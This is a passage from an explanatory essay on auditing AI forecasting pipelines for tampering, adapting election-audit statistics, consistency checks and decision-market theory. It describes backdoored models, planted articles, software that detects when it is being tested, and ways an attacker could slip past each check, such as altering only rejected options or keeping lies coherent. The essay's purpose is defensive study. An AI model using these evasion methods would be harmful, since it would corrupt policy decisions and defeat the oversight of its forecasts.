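Parallel testing is meant to catch that kind of software by casting known votes on election day, on machines that voters could otherwise have used. In 2019 the campaign group Verified Voting removed parallel testing from its *Policy on Direct Recording Electronic Voting Machines and Ballot Marking Devices*, because few if any places had used it and nobody had shown that it worked.

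Stark and Xie (2019), in *They may look and look, yet not see*, explain why it is so hard to catch tampering by testing. They studied ballot-marking devices, which print a ballot from the choices a voter makes on a screen. If a device altered 1% of ballots at random, 300 test votes would give a 95% chance of catching it. But one device handles only about 140 voters a day, so that much testing would leave no time for voting.

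A real attacker would target particular ballots. Software could alter votes only for people who use large type or the audio interface, since they may be less likely to notice. Even under simplified assumptions, Stark and Xie count about 6 million different ways to use a device, too many to test. If officials set certain machines aside for testing, the software could also detect them, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests. Rivest adds that an accomplice could secretly signal to the software that a real voter is using the machine.

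Forecasting pipelines are in some ways easier to test than voting systems. Testing them doesn't keep voters waiting, and at the $8 that Alexander paid for a forecast, 300 test questions would cost $2,400. The testers also know which subjects matter most. They should send their questions from ordinary staff accounts, at ordinary times and in the usual wording. They should ask about current events, because a question whose deadline has passed would reveal the test.

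Testers can send a current question, whose answer is not yet known, to the live pipeline and a sealed copy of the approved one at the same time. Both should search the same saved documents, or differences in what they find could look like tampering. If the live pipeline gives measure A 0.55 and the sealed copy gives 0.62, the testers should check whether someone has changed the live one. A backdoor already present in the approved model would affect both pipelines, so comparing them would not reveal it.

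### Recomputing a random sample

The ministry can also have another team check real forecasts after the pipeline has made them. The team takes a forecast's file from the archive, runs the approved model on the saved documents with the saved settings, and compares the new forecast with the original.

The team should choose its sample only after the pipeline has published its hashes, using dice or another unpredictable method. The National Academies describe a similar safeguard in some cryptographic voting systems. A voter can have the machine encrypt a ballot, then cancel that ballot and check that the encryption was correct. The machine can't predict which ballots voters will check, so any ballot it encrypts incorrectly could reveal the tampering.

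If someone altered 1% of a large set of forecasts, the chance that a random sample of 300 would miss them all is

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

| Share of forecasts altered | Chance that a sample of 300 misses them all | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost none | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2,995 |

Auditing a random sample of forecasts protects well against an attacker who keeps interfering, but poorly against one who interferes only once. If the ministry makes 1,000 forecasts in a year and an attacker alters only the one about closing the border, a random sample of 300 has a 70% chance of missing it. By the earlier estimate, that altered forecast could cost an average of 1.5 billion.

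Random samples work better for elections than for forecasts because each ballot has the same weight in one total. An attacker has to alter enough votes to change the winner, and the wider the reported margin, the more votes that takes. But a single forecast can decide a policy. The ministry should therefore recompute every forecast that decides something important, before officials act if there is time. This should include forecasts behind decisions that didn't look close, because an attacker may have created the wide margin. The random sample is still worth taking for routine forecasts, where it can reveal a widespread fault and discourage insiders from tampering.

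### Where forecasts differ from ballots

A hand-marked ballot is the voter's choice, so auditors don't need to check it against an earlier source. A forecasting archive may hold false inputs, such as a planted article or a reading from a temperature sensor that someone heated. A team that recomputes the forecast from that archive will get the same 0.55 for measure A, because it will use the same false inputs.

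Ballot-marking devices create a similar problem, since voters typically spend less than three seconds looking at the printout. Stark and Xie point out that if the device printed the wrong name and nobody noticed, even a perfect hand count may not show who won. A recomputation audit can show that a forecast follows from its inputs, but the ministry still needs the earlier checks on documents and measurements. Once somebody exposes a false article, staff can search the archive for every forecast that used it and rerun those forecasts without it.

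People can also check an election by counting the ballots by hand, but nobody can work out by hand what a language model should have answered. Rerunning the approved model would reveal that someone had used a different model for the original forecast, but a backdoor in the approved model would produce the same bias again. The National Academies say that software used in an audit must be independent of the software that counted the votes. For forecasts, that means giving the archive to a different model or a panel of human forecasters. Their forecasts may differ from the original by several percentage points even without tampering, so they could miss a change of 0.07. By Rivest's test, a pipeline that relies on a language model is not software-independent.

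Random variation makes even the same model hard to check. Lu and Zhang's forecasts differed by 0.06 on average between two runs, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.05 for each run. If the original forecast was the average of ten runs and the auditors average ten more, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

0.05 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.022

A change of 0.07 would then be about three standard errors. A change of 0.04, enough to reverse the choice between A and B, would be only 1.8, and forecasts made without tampering would differ by at least that much about 7% of the time. With 30 runs on each side, the 0.04 change would also reach three standard errors. The auditors cannot make up for a shortage of original runs by doing more of their own, so the ministry has to do enough runs when it makes the forecast.

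Saving the random seeds may let auditors repeat a forecast exactly, but a different computer or software version can still change the answer. The vendor may have retired the model by the time of the audit, so the contract should require the vendor to keep old versions available. Steps that involve no randomness, such as taking a median, should match to the last digit.

One mismatch is therefore weaker evidence of tampering than it would be in an election, where a properly working machine should almost never record a vote for one candidate as a vote for another. If auditors flag any forecast that differs by three standard errors or more, they will flag about one in every 370 honest forecasts by chance. They should rerun a flagged forecast and compare the saved answers and settings before accusing anyone.

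Secrecy is the hardest difference to overcome. Texas could roll its dice in public, and election observers can watch people count ballots without learning how anyone voted. A ministry often cannot reveal which options it is considering, and anyone who audits its forecasts will learn its thresholds and margins, which an attacker wants to know. Security-cleared staff from a national audit office or another department could do the audits, as long as they do not report to the officials whose forecasts they check. Each auditor could be given only a few files. A parliamentary inquiry could use the published hashes to confirm years later that the files it receives are the ones the ministry had at the time.

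## Looking for tampering in scored forecasts

Comparing forecasts with outcomes can reveal tampering that a rerun from the archive would miss because it would reproduce the same altered forecasts. If a pipeline gives a 50% chance to each of several hundred events and only 45% of them happen, something has probably pushed its forecasts up, even if the files show no sign of tampering. But outcomes also vary by chance, and most ministries have few of them to compare against.

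### How many resolved questions it takes

The simplest test compares the average forecast with the share of events that happened. Suppose tampering shifts every forecast by *d*, and each event has a chance of about *p*. The ministry then needs about this many resolved questions:

*n* = 6.18 *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no shift. The formula simplifies one in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome. The 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.842)². Without a shift, the average is more than 1.645 standard errors too high 5% of the time, and the extra 0.842 raises the chance of detection from 50% to 80%. The test detects shifts in only one direction, so the ministry has to decide beforehand whether it suspects forecasts that are too high or too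 low.

For events with a chance near 0.5, the formula gives:

| Tampering | Average shift | Resolved questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every forecast, by 0.10 | 0.10 | 155 |
| Every forecast, by 0.05 | 0.05 | 620 |
| One forecast in 10, by 0.05 | 0.005 | 62,000 |
| One forecast in 100, by 0.05 | 0.0005 | About 6 million |

No ministry will have 6 million resolved questions. The closed RAND Forecasting Initiative left 298 resolved questions, which is enough to detect a shift of about 0.07 if the shift affected every question.

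The test also assumes that the pipeline was already well calibrated. Without any attack, Lu and Zhang's three small forecasters gave "yes" an average chance of 39% to 49%, although only 15% of the questions resolved "yes". A ministry with a similarly miscalibrated pipeline should compare its recent errors with its earlier ones. The average error in each period is noisy, so detecting a shift of 0.05 would take about 1,240 resolved questions per period.

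Brier scores are a weaker guide to tampering. Even if the ministry could compare its pipeline with one that always gave the true probability, it would need scores on about 2,500 questions to detect a shift of 0.05 in its forecast probabilities. Tampering may not even reduce average accuracy, as the tests with planted news showed.

### Comparing forecasts in pairs

Most of the noise comes from the outcomes, and a second forecast of the same question removes it. If the pipeline forecasts *p*, an independent pipeline forecasts *q* and the outcome is *o*, the difference between their errors is

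(*p* − *o*) − (*q* − *o*) = *p* − *q*

The outcome cancels, so the ministry does not even have to wait for the question to resolve. The only noise left is the usual disagreement between the two forecasters. If that has a standard deviation of *s*, the ministry needs about 6.18 *s*²/*d*² questions:

| Usual disagreement (*s*) | Questions needed to detect a shift of 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.08 | 16 |
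| 0.15 | 56 |
| 0.25 | 155 |

With a standard deviation of 0.08, the ministry needs 16 questions instead of 620 outcomes. It needs one or two more questions if it has to estimate the standard deviation from the same set. It should also subtract any usual difference between the forecasters, since one may simply hedge more than the other.

A figure of 0.08 may be too low, since two runs of one of Lu and Zhang's forecasters differed by about that much. Two different pipelines will probably differ more, unless each averages many runs. The ministry should measure the difference on ordinary questions before relying on the table.

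The 16 questions must also be reasonably independent. If they all concern one outbreak and the disagreements have a correlation of 0.2 between any two questions, they provide only as much evidence as four independent questions. Adding more questions about that outbreak could never provide more evidence than five independent questions would.

If the second model were similar to the first, their forecasts would differ less, so the test would need fewer questions. But the same false article would also be more likely to distort both forecasts. If tampering moves both forecasts equally, the difference between them stays the same and the test can't detect it. If it moves the second forecast half as far as the first, the ministry needs 63 questions instead of 16. The comparison therefore works only if the second forecaster is independent of the first.

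A panel of people is harder to reach through the pipeline's servers, and having one forecast 16 questions is affordable. The panel should forecast before seeing the pipeline's answer, because otherwise its forecasts may drift towards that answer. Lu and Zhang recommend monitoring forecasts by comparing them with those of a crowd or a market, though they did not test this.

Market prices are a convenient benchmark, but untampered models often disagree with them. In *TimeSeek* (2026), the size of each model's errors correlated at only 0.19 to 0.41 with the size of the market's errors. Models did relatively well when the market price was near 50% and badly when it was near 0 or 100%. A gap between a pipeline's forecast and a market price near 0 or 100% may therefore be an ordinary model mistake, so the ministry should measure normal disagreement separately for these markets and for those priced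 near 50%.

When two forecasters disagree, their forecasts alone do not show which one is wrong. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) presents a method that can help once outcomes are known. It gives a running range for the average difference between the two forecasters' scores, and the range remains valid however often someone checks it. Choe and Ramdas tried the method on baseball and weather forecasts.

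### Tests that run every day

A ministry will want to check for tampering as each result comes in, but ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single check. Checking a standard two-sided 5% test ten times at equal intervals raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%.

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year. If she notices a bias after six months and tests early, the usual p-value is no longer valid. If she waits, the bias may reverse in the second half of the year and cancel out.

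Their solution uses e-values, which work like the running score in a ballot-polling audit. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. The score is the product of successive e-values. The alarm level is 20 for a 5% risk, as in the audit, and 100 for a 1% risk.

Here is a simple version for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the ministry suspects that someone is raising its forecasts by 0.05. Each time a question with a forecast of 0.50 resolves, it updates the score:

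event happens: new score = old score × 0.45 / 0.50

event does not happen: new score = old score × 0.55 / 0.50

If the true chance is 0.50, the two multipliers, 0.9 and 1.1, average 1. If it is 0.45, the score tends to grow. It would reach 20 after about 600 questions on average, and would do so within about 870 questions four times out of five. The single test needed 620 questions for the same chance of detection, so being able to check every day requires about 40% more questions.

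This score reacts more slowly to tampering that begins after a long period without any. After 600 untampered questions, it will typically have fallen to about 0.05, so it would take about twice as long to reach 20 as a newly started score. Restarting the score every year avoids this, but the 5% limit on false alarms then applies to each year separately.

Arnold and colleagues' tests are for forecasts that give a probability distribution over possible values, such as next week's case count. They record where each outcome falls in its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are calibrated, each tenth of the distribution should contain a tenth of the outcomes. The tests use past errors to choose which pattern to check for next, so the user need not guess the direction of the bias. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2022) presents an e-value test for yes-or-no forecasts. An idealised version of that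 test can detect essentially any kind of miscalibration.

Long-range forecasts need a higher threshold because new forecasts go out before earlier ones resolve. For monthly forecasts made 12 months ahead, Arnold and colleagues split the results into 12 series and average the highest score each series has reached. Keeping the chance of a false alarm below 1% then requires a threshold of about 675 instead of 100.

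Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied such a test to several statistical models of inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. For one model of US inflation a month ahead, the score climbed to around 10,000 during the 1990s and then fell. An ordinary test of the whole period gave no sign of a problem, with a p-value of 0.97, because the model's ranges were too wide at first and too narrow later, and the errors offset each other.

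The score fell because the errors had changed direction while the test still checked for the old pattern. A falling score therefore does not prove that forecasts have improved, and an attacker could exploit this by switching the direction of the errors. The tests also tended to lose power at longer forecast horizons.

The same type of model forecast euro-area inflation well until late 2022. Its score then rose to around 10 million after the post-pandemic surge in prices, although nobody had tampered with it. False alarms like this will tend to come in a crisis, when officials most need the forecast and conditions have changed enough to make even a model nobody has tampered with fail.

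Some pipelines have a stable bias that users know about, which would repeatedly set off a calibration test. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a test that suits these pipelines because it responds only when calibration changes. However, any tampering that began before the monitoring would be part of the test's baseline.

### Testing by topic, beneficiary and margin

A paired comparison is still weak if the ministry averages over all its questions. If someone shifts one forecast in 100 by 0.05, the ministry would need about 158,000 pairs to detect the change, but only 16 if it tested just the affected subject. The ministry should therefore group its questions by what an attacker might want.

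Topic is the obvious grouping, but an attacker may raise some forecasts on a topic and lower others. Suppose the company that supplies measure B has an interest in 16 questions. On eight of them a higher forecast would help the company, and on the other eight a lower one would:

| Questions | Average difference from the independent pipeline |
|---|---|
| Eight where a higher forecast helps the supplier | +0.05 |
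| Eight where a lower forecast helps the supplier | −0.05 |
| All 16 | 0 |
| All 16, counting shifts in the supplier's favour as positive | +0.05 |

A test of the topic as a whole would show no sign of tampering, but after the ministry reverses the sign on the eight questions where a lower forecast helps the possible beneficiary, the average is 2.5 standard errors above zero. Someone who has not seen the forecasts should mark which direction helps each possible beneficiary, because it is easy to invent a motive after seeing the forecasts.

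The ministry can also group questions by decision margin, since an attacker has little reason to alter a forecast that cannot change a decision. It should calculate the margins from the independent pipeline, in case the attacker has already widened them in the main one. It can then count how often the main pipeline favours the same company when the two pipelines' forecasts support different options. Suppose this happened in 10 of 12 such decisions. If the main pipeline were equally likely to favour or disfavour the company each time, it would favour the company in 10 or more of the 12 only 1.9% of the time.

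*Bet on Features* (2026) develops continuous tests of this kind, which check calibration against a list of features instead of only on average. The tests are for forecasts of quantiles, such as the case count that an outbreak has a 90% chance of staying below, so a ministry would have to adapt them for yes-or-no questions. Keeping a separate running score for each group would be a simpler start.

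Testing more groups produces more false alarms. With 50 independent groups and a 5% test on each, the ministry would have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. Using a 0.1% test on each group keeps that chance below 5%, but raises the number of questions needed in each group from 16 to 40. A short list of plausible beneficiaries is therefore better than a long one. Testing a short list will still miss an attacker who alters only one or two forecasts, because a single shift of 0.07 is smaller than the usual disagreement of 0.08.

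### Consistency checks that need no outcome

Some errors show up as soon as a pipeline answers several related questions. If it gives measure A a 0.55 chance of containing the outbreak and a 0.38 chance of failing to, at least one number must be wrong, because the two should add up to 1. Consistency checks like this also work for options the ministry never chooses.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested eight language models with ten such checks. To measure how badly a set of forecasts clashed, they calculated how much someone could be certain to win by betting against it. A set failed if the clash was at least as bad as giving an event and its opposite a combined chance of 110%. They then compared each model's consistency with its Brier score, using questions from forecasting platforms and others written from news articles. These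 are four of the checks, with the failure rates of OpenAI's o1-mini:

| Rule | Failures (platforms / news) | Correlation with Brier score (platforms / news) |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| An event is no likelier than something it implies | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
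| The chance of *P*, times the chance of *Q* given *P*, equals the chance of both | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |

*A positive correlation means that less consistent models forecast less accurately.*

How well a forecaster followed the rule about conditional forecasts, in the last row, was the best predictor of its accuracy on the platform questions and one of the best on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Making a model more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks.

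Later work found that models differ widely in how consistent their forecasts are. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the chances of 14 overlapping events in the next day's share prices. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model ranged from 0.2% to 20% of the stake, although the models' Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of its models did very well, but on only two simple checks.

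Small changes in wording can cause false alarms. For the most consistent model, Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant remarks, such as a user mentioning a morning coffee, could raise inconsistency, in some cases about tenfold. Asking about all 14 events at once almost eliminated the inconsistency. Testers should therefore ask each question in a separate session, so that the model cannot adjust its answers to fit each other, and use the same wording each time.

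A lie that changes all the related forecasts together will still pass. In this example, every question assumes that the ministry adopts measure A:

| Question | Honest | One number altered | Coherent lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will A contain the outbreak? | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Will A fail to contain it? | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| If A contains it, will schools reopen on time? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
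| Will A contain it and schools reopen on time? | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.275 |

In the third column, the first two forecasts do not add up to 1, and 0.55 × 0.50 does not equal 0.31. In the last column, all the forecasts are consistent with one another. The checks compare forecasts only with each other, not with the outbreak itself. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

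An attacker may keep the forecasts consistent without trying. A false report that policy A failed abroad would lower the forecast that A will succeed and raise the forecast that it will fail, if the model reads the report for both questions. Consistency checks are therefore more likely to catch someone who edits a single number near the end of the pipeline than someone who plants a false report.

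Even that edit might go undetected, because the 0.07 gap between 0.93 and 1 is small enough to fall below Paleka and colleagues' threshold. A stricter threshold would flag untampered models even more often, so the ministry should instead measure how inconsistent its pipeline normally is on each subject and look for changes.

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) uses a similar check to find the direction of a bias, asking models for the chances of both success and failure. A model that gives a start-up a 70% chance of success but only a 15% chance of failure leans towards optimism. Fourteen of the 16 models tested leaned that way, so even a model that hasn't been tampered with may well have a gap. A ministry should therefore compare the gap for measure A with the gap for measure B.

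Some systems repair inconsistent forecasts automatically, which can destroy evidence of tampering. Adjusting 0.55 and 0.38 equally until they add up to 1 gives 0.585 and 0.415. The forecast for A is still 0.035 too low, but the two forecasts no longer conflict. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* found that forcing forecasts to agree removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A model trained to reconcile forecasts by reading the reasoning behind them improved it by 9.3% and removed 82–90% of the inconsistency. With either method, the ministry should save the original forecasts and check them before any repair.

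### Setting the alarm

Suppose the ministry monitors 100 subjects and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a year. It should expect about one false alarm a year. If someone tampers with one of the subjects every ten years, and the tests catch 80% of cases, the ministry should expect only 0.08 true alarms a year, so about 7% of alarms would be real.

As with an evacuation, whether a 7% chance of tampering justifies an investigation depends on the ratio of the investigation's cost to the loss it could prevent. Suppose a first look at the documents and settings costs 20,000 in staff time and would stop any tampering. If tampering flipped the choice between A and B, the average loss would be 40 million, so a look is worthwhile if the chance of tampering is above 0.05%. For the leaflet campaign, where the average loss is 50,000, the chance must be above 40%. Using one threshold for every subject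 would therefore lead to too few investigations for some decisions and too many for others.

For the most important decisions, the ministry could take a first look whenever the two pipelines rank different options first, without waiting for a statistical test. It should expect such disagreements often. If A's 0.04 lead over B in the main pipeline is genuine and the usual disagreement is 0.08 for each option, an untampered second pipeline would still rank B above A about 36% of the time.

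A running score of 20 could prompt a first look, while stronger action could wait until the score reaches 100, which Grob and colleagues treat as a clear rejection. These thresholds are often cautious. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) notes that false alarms can be much rarer in practice than the guaranteed limit, and adjusts the threshold without changing the score. A ministry could simulate thousands of years of outcomes, treating its own forecasts as the true probabilities, and choose the threshold that gives a false alarm in 1% of those years. The simulation should keep related questions linked, because treating them as independent would set the threshold too low.

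False alarms take up staff time, but their other effects are often worse. Investigating may delay a decision during an outbreak, or put an innocent colleague under suspicion. After several false alarms, officials may stop paying attention, as people do with weather warnings. An attacker could also provoke a false alarm, for example by tampering with the independent pipeline so that officials distrust a genuine forecast.

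## Checking forecasts about options that were not chosen

If a health ministry chooses measure B over measure A, it finds out whether B contained the outbreak but not whether A would have. An attacker who makes A look worse than it is can therefore keep the ministry from seeing the result that would expose the tampering.

### Why outcomes cannot reveal a lowered forecast

Suppose the ministry always takes the option with the best forecast, and it sees 0.55 for A and 0.58 for B. Either A really is the weaker measure, or someone has lowered its forecast from 0.62:

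| | Honest forecast | Lowered forecast |
|---|---|---|
| True chance that A would work | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Forecast for A | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Forecast for B | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Measure the ministry uses | B | B |
| True chance that B works | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The columns differ only in the first row, which the ministry cannot observe. Its forecasts, choices and outcomes have the same probabilities in both cases, so any test based on them raises an alarm equally often in both. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when no one has altered the forecast, it also has only a 5% chance of an alarm when someone has lowered the forecast. The ministry would catch tampering just as often by investigating one decision in 20 at random.

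More data doesn't help. B's chance of success is 0.58 either way, so every multiplier in a running score like the one for daily checks would be 1, and the score would still be 1 after a thousand decisions.

The forecasts in the right-hand column are observationally correct, since they are right about the option the ministry took, but counterfactually incorrect. These terms come from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025).

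The proof covers only tests that use outcomes. The two cases may still differ in the documents the pipeline read, the hash of the model it ran, or a second pipeline's forecast for A, so checking these matters most for rejected options.

The attacker could instead have raised the forecast for B from 0.58 to 0.66, above A's untampered forecast of 0.62. The ministry would then use B and find that it worked 58% of the time instead of 66%. By the sample-size formula for scored forecasts, about 217 uses of B would give an 80% chance of detecting this. Lowering A's forecast leaves no such evidence, so a well-informed attacker who wants B chosen will do that instead. Auditors who have time to check only one option's documents should usually start with the option that was not chosen.

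A careless attacker may still get caught. If someone lowers every forecast for A by 0.07, the ministry will still choose A when it is far enough ahead, and will see it succeed more often than forecast. To avoid this, the attacker has to lower A's forecast only when doing so changes the choice, which requires knowing both forecasts. Keeping the margins secret makes that harder.

### What decision markets teach about rejected options

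Economists and computer scientists faced the same problem when they tried to pay people for honest advice. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option and officials use the prices to choose. The market cancels all bets on the options officials reject.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of how cancelling bets on the option that was not chosen can reward a lie. A company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. Market prices put the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader knows that solar's chance is 1/3 and agrees with the market about wind. If the trader only corrects the solar price, the company picks wind, the market cancels the solar bets, and the trader earns nothing. If the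 trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar. The trader then gets paid for correcting the solar price and loses nothing by lying about wind, because the wind bets are cancelled.

Othman and Sandholm first pointed out this incentive in 2010. They showed that common scoring methods can reward dishonesty when the decision-maker always chooses the option with the best forecast, a practice they called the max decision rule. Boeken and colleagues extend this result by showing that, under this kind of rule, no scoring method can both encourage honest forecasts and penalise every error about the options that officials reject.

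A forecaster paid for accuracy may also steer officials towards whatever is easiest to predict. Suppose the health ministry has a third measure, C, with a 5% chance of success. An honest forecaster's expected Brier score is about 0.24 if the ministry uses A or B. If the forecaster claims that A and B are hopeless and the ministry tries C instead, the expected score is 0.05. A ministry that ranks its suppliers by Brier score alone could therefore encourage bad advice from a company with no stake in any of the measures.

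Chen and colleagues prove that a market can reward honesty about every option, whatever the final prices, only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Their proof resembles the comparison in the table. If two traders disagree only about an option that officials will never choose, they would both expect the same payment for any given forecast. The payments therefore cannot give both traders a reason to tell the truth.

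The remedy is to choose partly at random and divide each score by the chance of the choice that officials made:

payment = score / chance of choosing that option

If the ministry uses A 5% of the time, it multiplies A's score by 20. The forecaster's expected score for A is then 0.05 × 20 × the original score, the same as if the ministry always used A. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant might mark any question, and the rarely marked ones count for more, students have reason to work on all of them.

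Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, apply the same idea to shares that people can trade. When the ministry has a 5% chance of using A, a share in A's success pays $20 if the ministry uses A and it works, and nothing otherwise. The ministry can make the chance as small as it likes, but smaller chances make payments more erratic. At 0.1%, the share would have to pay $1,000.

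An experiment suggests that people exploit cancelled bets less than the theory predicts. In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) told online traders how many black balls were in each of two urns and let them trade on the chance of drawing a black ball. A computer then used the prices to choose an urn. Prices were somewhat less accurate when a lone trader could gain from misleading the computer, but this effect disappeared when a second trader was present.

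Random choice did more harm than the manipulation it was meant to prevent. The computer picked the worse urn 21.8% of the time when it followed the prices and 40.2% of the time when it chose partly at random, favoring the urn with the higher price. It used far more randomness than necessary. If it had followed the same prices but reversed only 5% of its choices, it would have picked the worse urn about 24% of the time.

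These traders cared only about their trading profits, whereas someone tampering with a ministry's forecasts wants a particular decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the owner of a banquet hall and gets a kickback if the mayor rents it. If the kickback is $1,000, the mayor can pay the forecaster for accuracy as usual and add $1,000 if the ceremony is held in the park. The forecaster then gains $1,000 either way and has no reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

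Boutilier shows that the mayor can limit how far the forecast strays from the truth even when she knows the kickback only roughly. It helps to make the reward for accuracy most sensitive near the probability at which she would change plans.

This method works only if the outcome can be seen whatever the mayor decides. Anyone can check whether it rained on the park, but if the ministry chooses B, nobody can see what A would have done. The ministry would also have to know about the stake and match it, and a covert attacker will hide it. If B's supplier stands to earn 300 million, excluding anyone connected with the supplier is much cheaper than matching that sum.

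The ministry can also ask one expert which measure to use and pay the expert a share of the benefit if it works. An expert with no other interest in the decision then wants the ministry to choose well, and the ministry never has to pick at random. Boeken and colleagues show that the ministry can add a bonus for an accurate forecast about the chosen option, as long as the bonus is too small to make a worse option attractive to the expert. If A's probability of success is 0.04 higher than B's, the bonus would have to be less than 4% of the payment for success. Neither payment rewards an accurate forecast about the option that was not chosen.

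### What it costs to choose at random

Trying A at random would also let the ministry check for tampering. To have an 80% chance of detecting that someone lowered A's forecasts from 0.62 to 0.55, it would need to use A about 312 times. If it chooses A in a random 5% of decisions, it would need about 6,240 decisions to reach that number. This would take 120 years for a ministry that makes one such decision a week, but about two and a half years for one that chooses separately for 200 districts every month.

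If A's forecast was honest, each use of A lowers the chance of containing an outbreak by 0.03, so 312 uses would leave about nine more outbreaks uncontained. A lower rate of random choice does not reduce this cost, because the test needs 312 uses of A in any case. It only takes longer, which matters if someone really is tampering:

| Share of decisions that use A | Decisions needed | Extra outbreaks not contained if A was honest | Extra outbreaks not contained if someone lowered A |
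|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,240 | 9 | 237 |
| 50% | 624 | 9 | 12 |

The last column counts the outbreaks that A would have contained while the ministry was still using B. If the ministry already has reason to doubt A's forecast, a short trial that splits decisions evenly is much better than years of occasional random picks.

Random choice is easiest to defend when experts don't know which option is better, the harm from a wrong choice is small or reversible, and an ethics board can stop the trial. Drawing lots may also be a fair way to share a treatment when there isn't enough for everyone. None of these reasons applies to ignoring a flood warning at random. Based on the earlier estimates of what a wrong choice would cost, taking the worse option 5% of the time would cost an average of 2,500 per leaflet decision and 75 million per border decision.

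A ministry could limit random choice to decisions where the forecasts are close, for example within 0.05 of each other. Choosing at random loses little in these cases, which are also the easiest to tamper with. An attacker could avoid the draw by pushing A's forecast below 0.53, but that requires lowering it by more than 0.09 instead of 0.04, and an independent pipeline is more likely to detect the larger change. The ministry should record both forecasts before the draw, and somebody outside the forecasting team should conduct it.

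### Conditional forecasts can give the wrong advice honestly

Suppose that half of all outbreaks are mild and half are severe. The ministry uses A in 80% of severe outbreaks but only 20% of mild ones, and uses B in the rest:

| | Success in mild outbreaks | Success in severe outbreaks | Success if used in every outbreak | Success where the ministry uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
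| B | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

A is better in both kinds of outbreak, but B succeeds more often in practice because the ministry gives it the easier cases. Someone who asks "if the ministry uses A, will it contain the outbreak?" could get an honest answer of 0.53, which is a conditional forecast. The minister instead needs a causal forecast, which predicts what using A would do to the outbreak the ministry faces.

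Alexander gives the example of a forecast that a bad economy may be more likely the year after Democrats win an election. That might be true only because the economy was already bad and voters blamed the Republicans. The forecast would then be correct, but it wouldn't show whether electing Democrats harms the economy.

This difference can look like tampering. If an untampered causal forecast gives A a 0.62 chance of success and A then succeeds 53% of the time, the ministry may suspect that someone inflated the forecast. An attacker could also create this confusion by changing a causal question into a conditional one. The question would look almost the same, but the forecasts would put B ahead.

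The simplest remedy is to put everything the ministry knows about the outbreak into the question, including its severity. The forecasts for a severe outbreak would then be 0.47 for A and 0.43 for B, which is the right order. Alexander suggests going further by having an AI forecast many combinations of circumstances, then comparing those that differ only in the choice. Ten yes-or-no circumstances would give 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast but feasible for an AI. At least one company does something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. Choosing between A and B at random solves the problem for scoring, because both options then get the same mix of mild and severe cases.

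### How well AI handles these questions

Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept of a conditional question. Experts at the institute told Alexander in November 2026 that they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, but that they expected it to improve gradually. They plan to have better measurements within a few months.

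The institute has also started testing models in simulated worlds, where researchers can go back and try the other option. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) began with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, in which researchers could create pairs of games that differed in one intervention. A larger version from November, also titled *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), tested 24 models in three simulators.

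For the larger version, the researchers played eight Freeciv games to turn 60, then continued each one 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event happened in 620 of a game's continuations, its true chance was about 0.62. Each model read a report on the game at turn 60 and made a forecast. It then learned one fact about what happened later and forecast again. The second forecasts answered conditional questions, because nobody had intervened to make the fact true.

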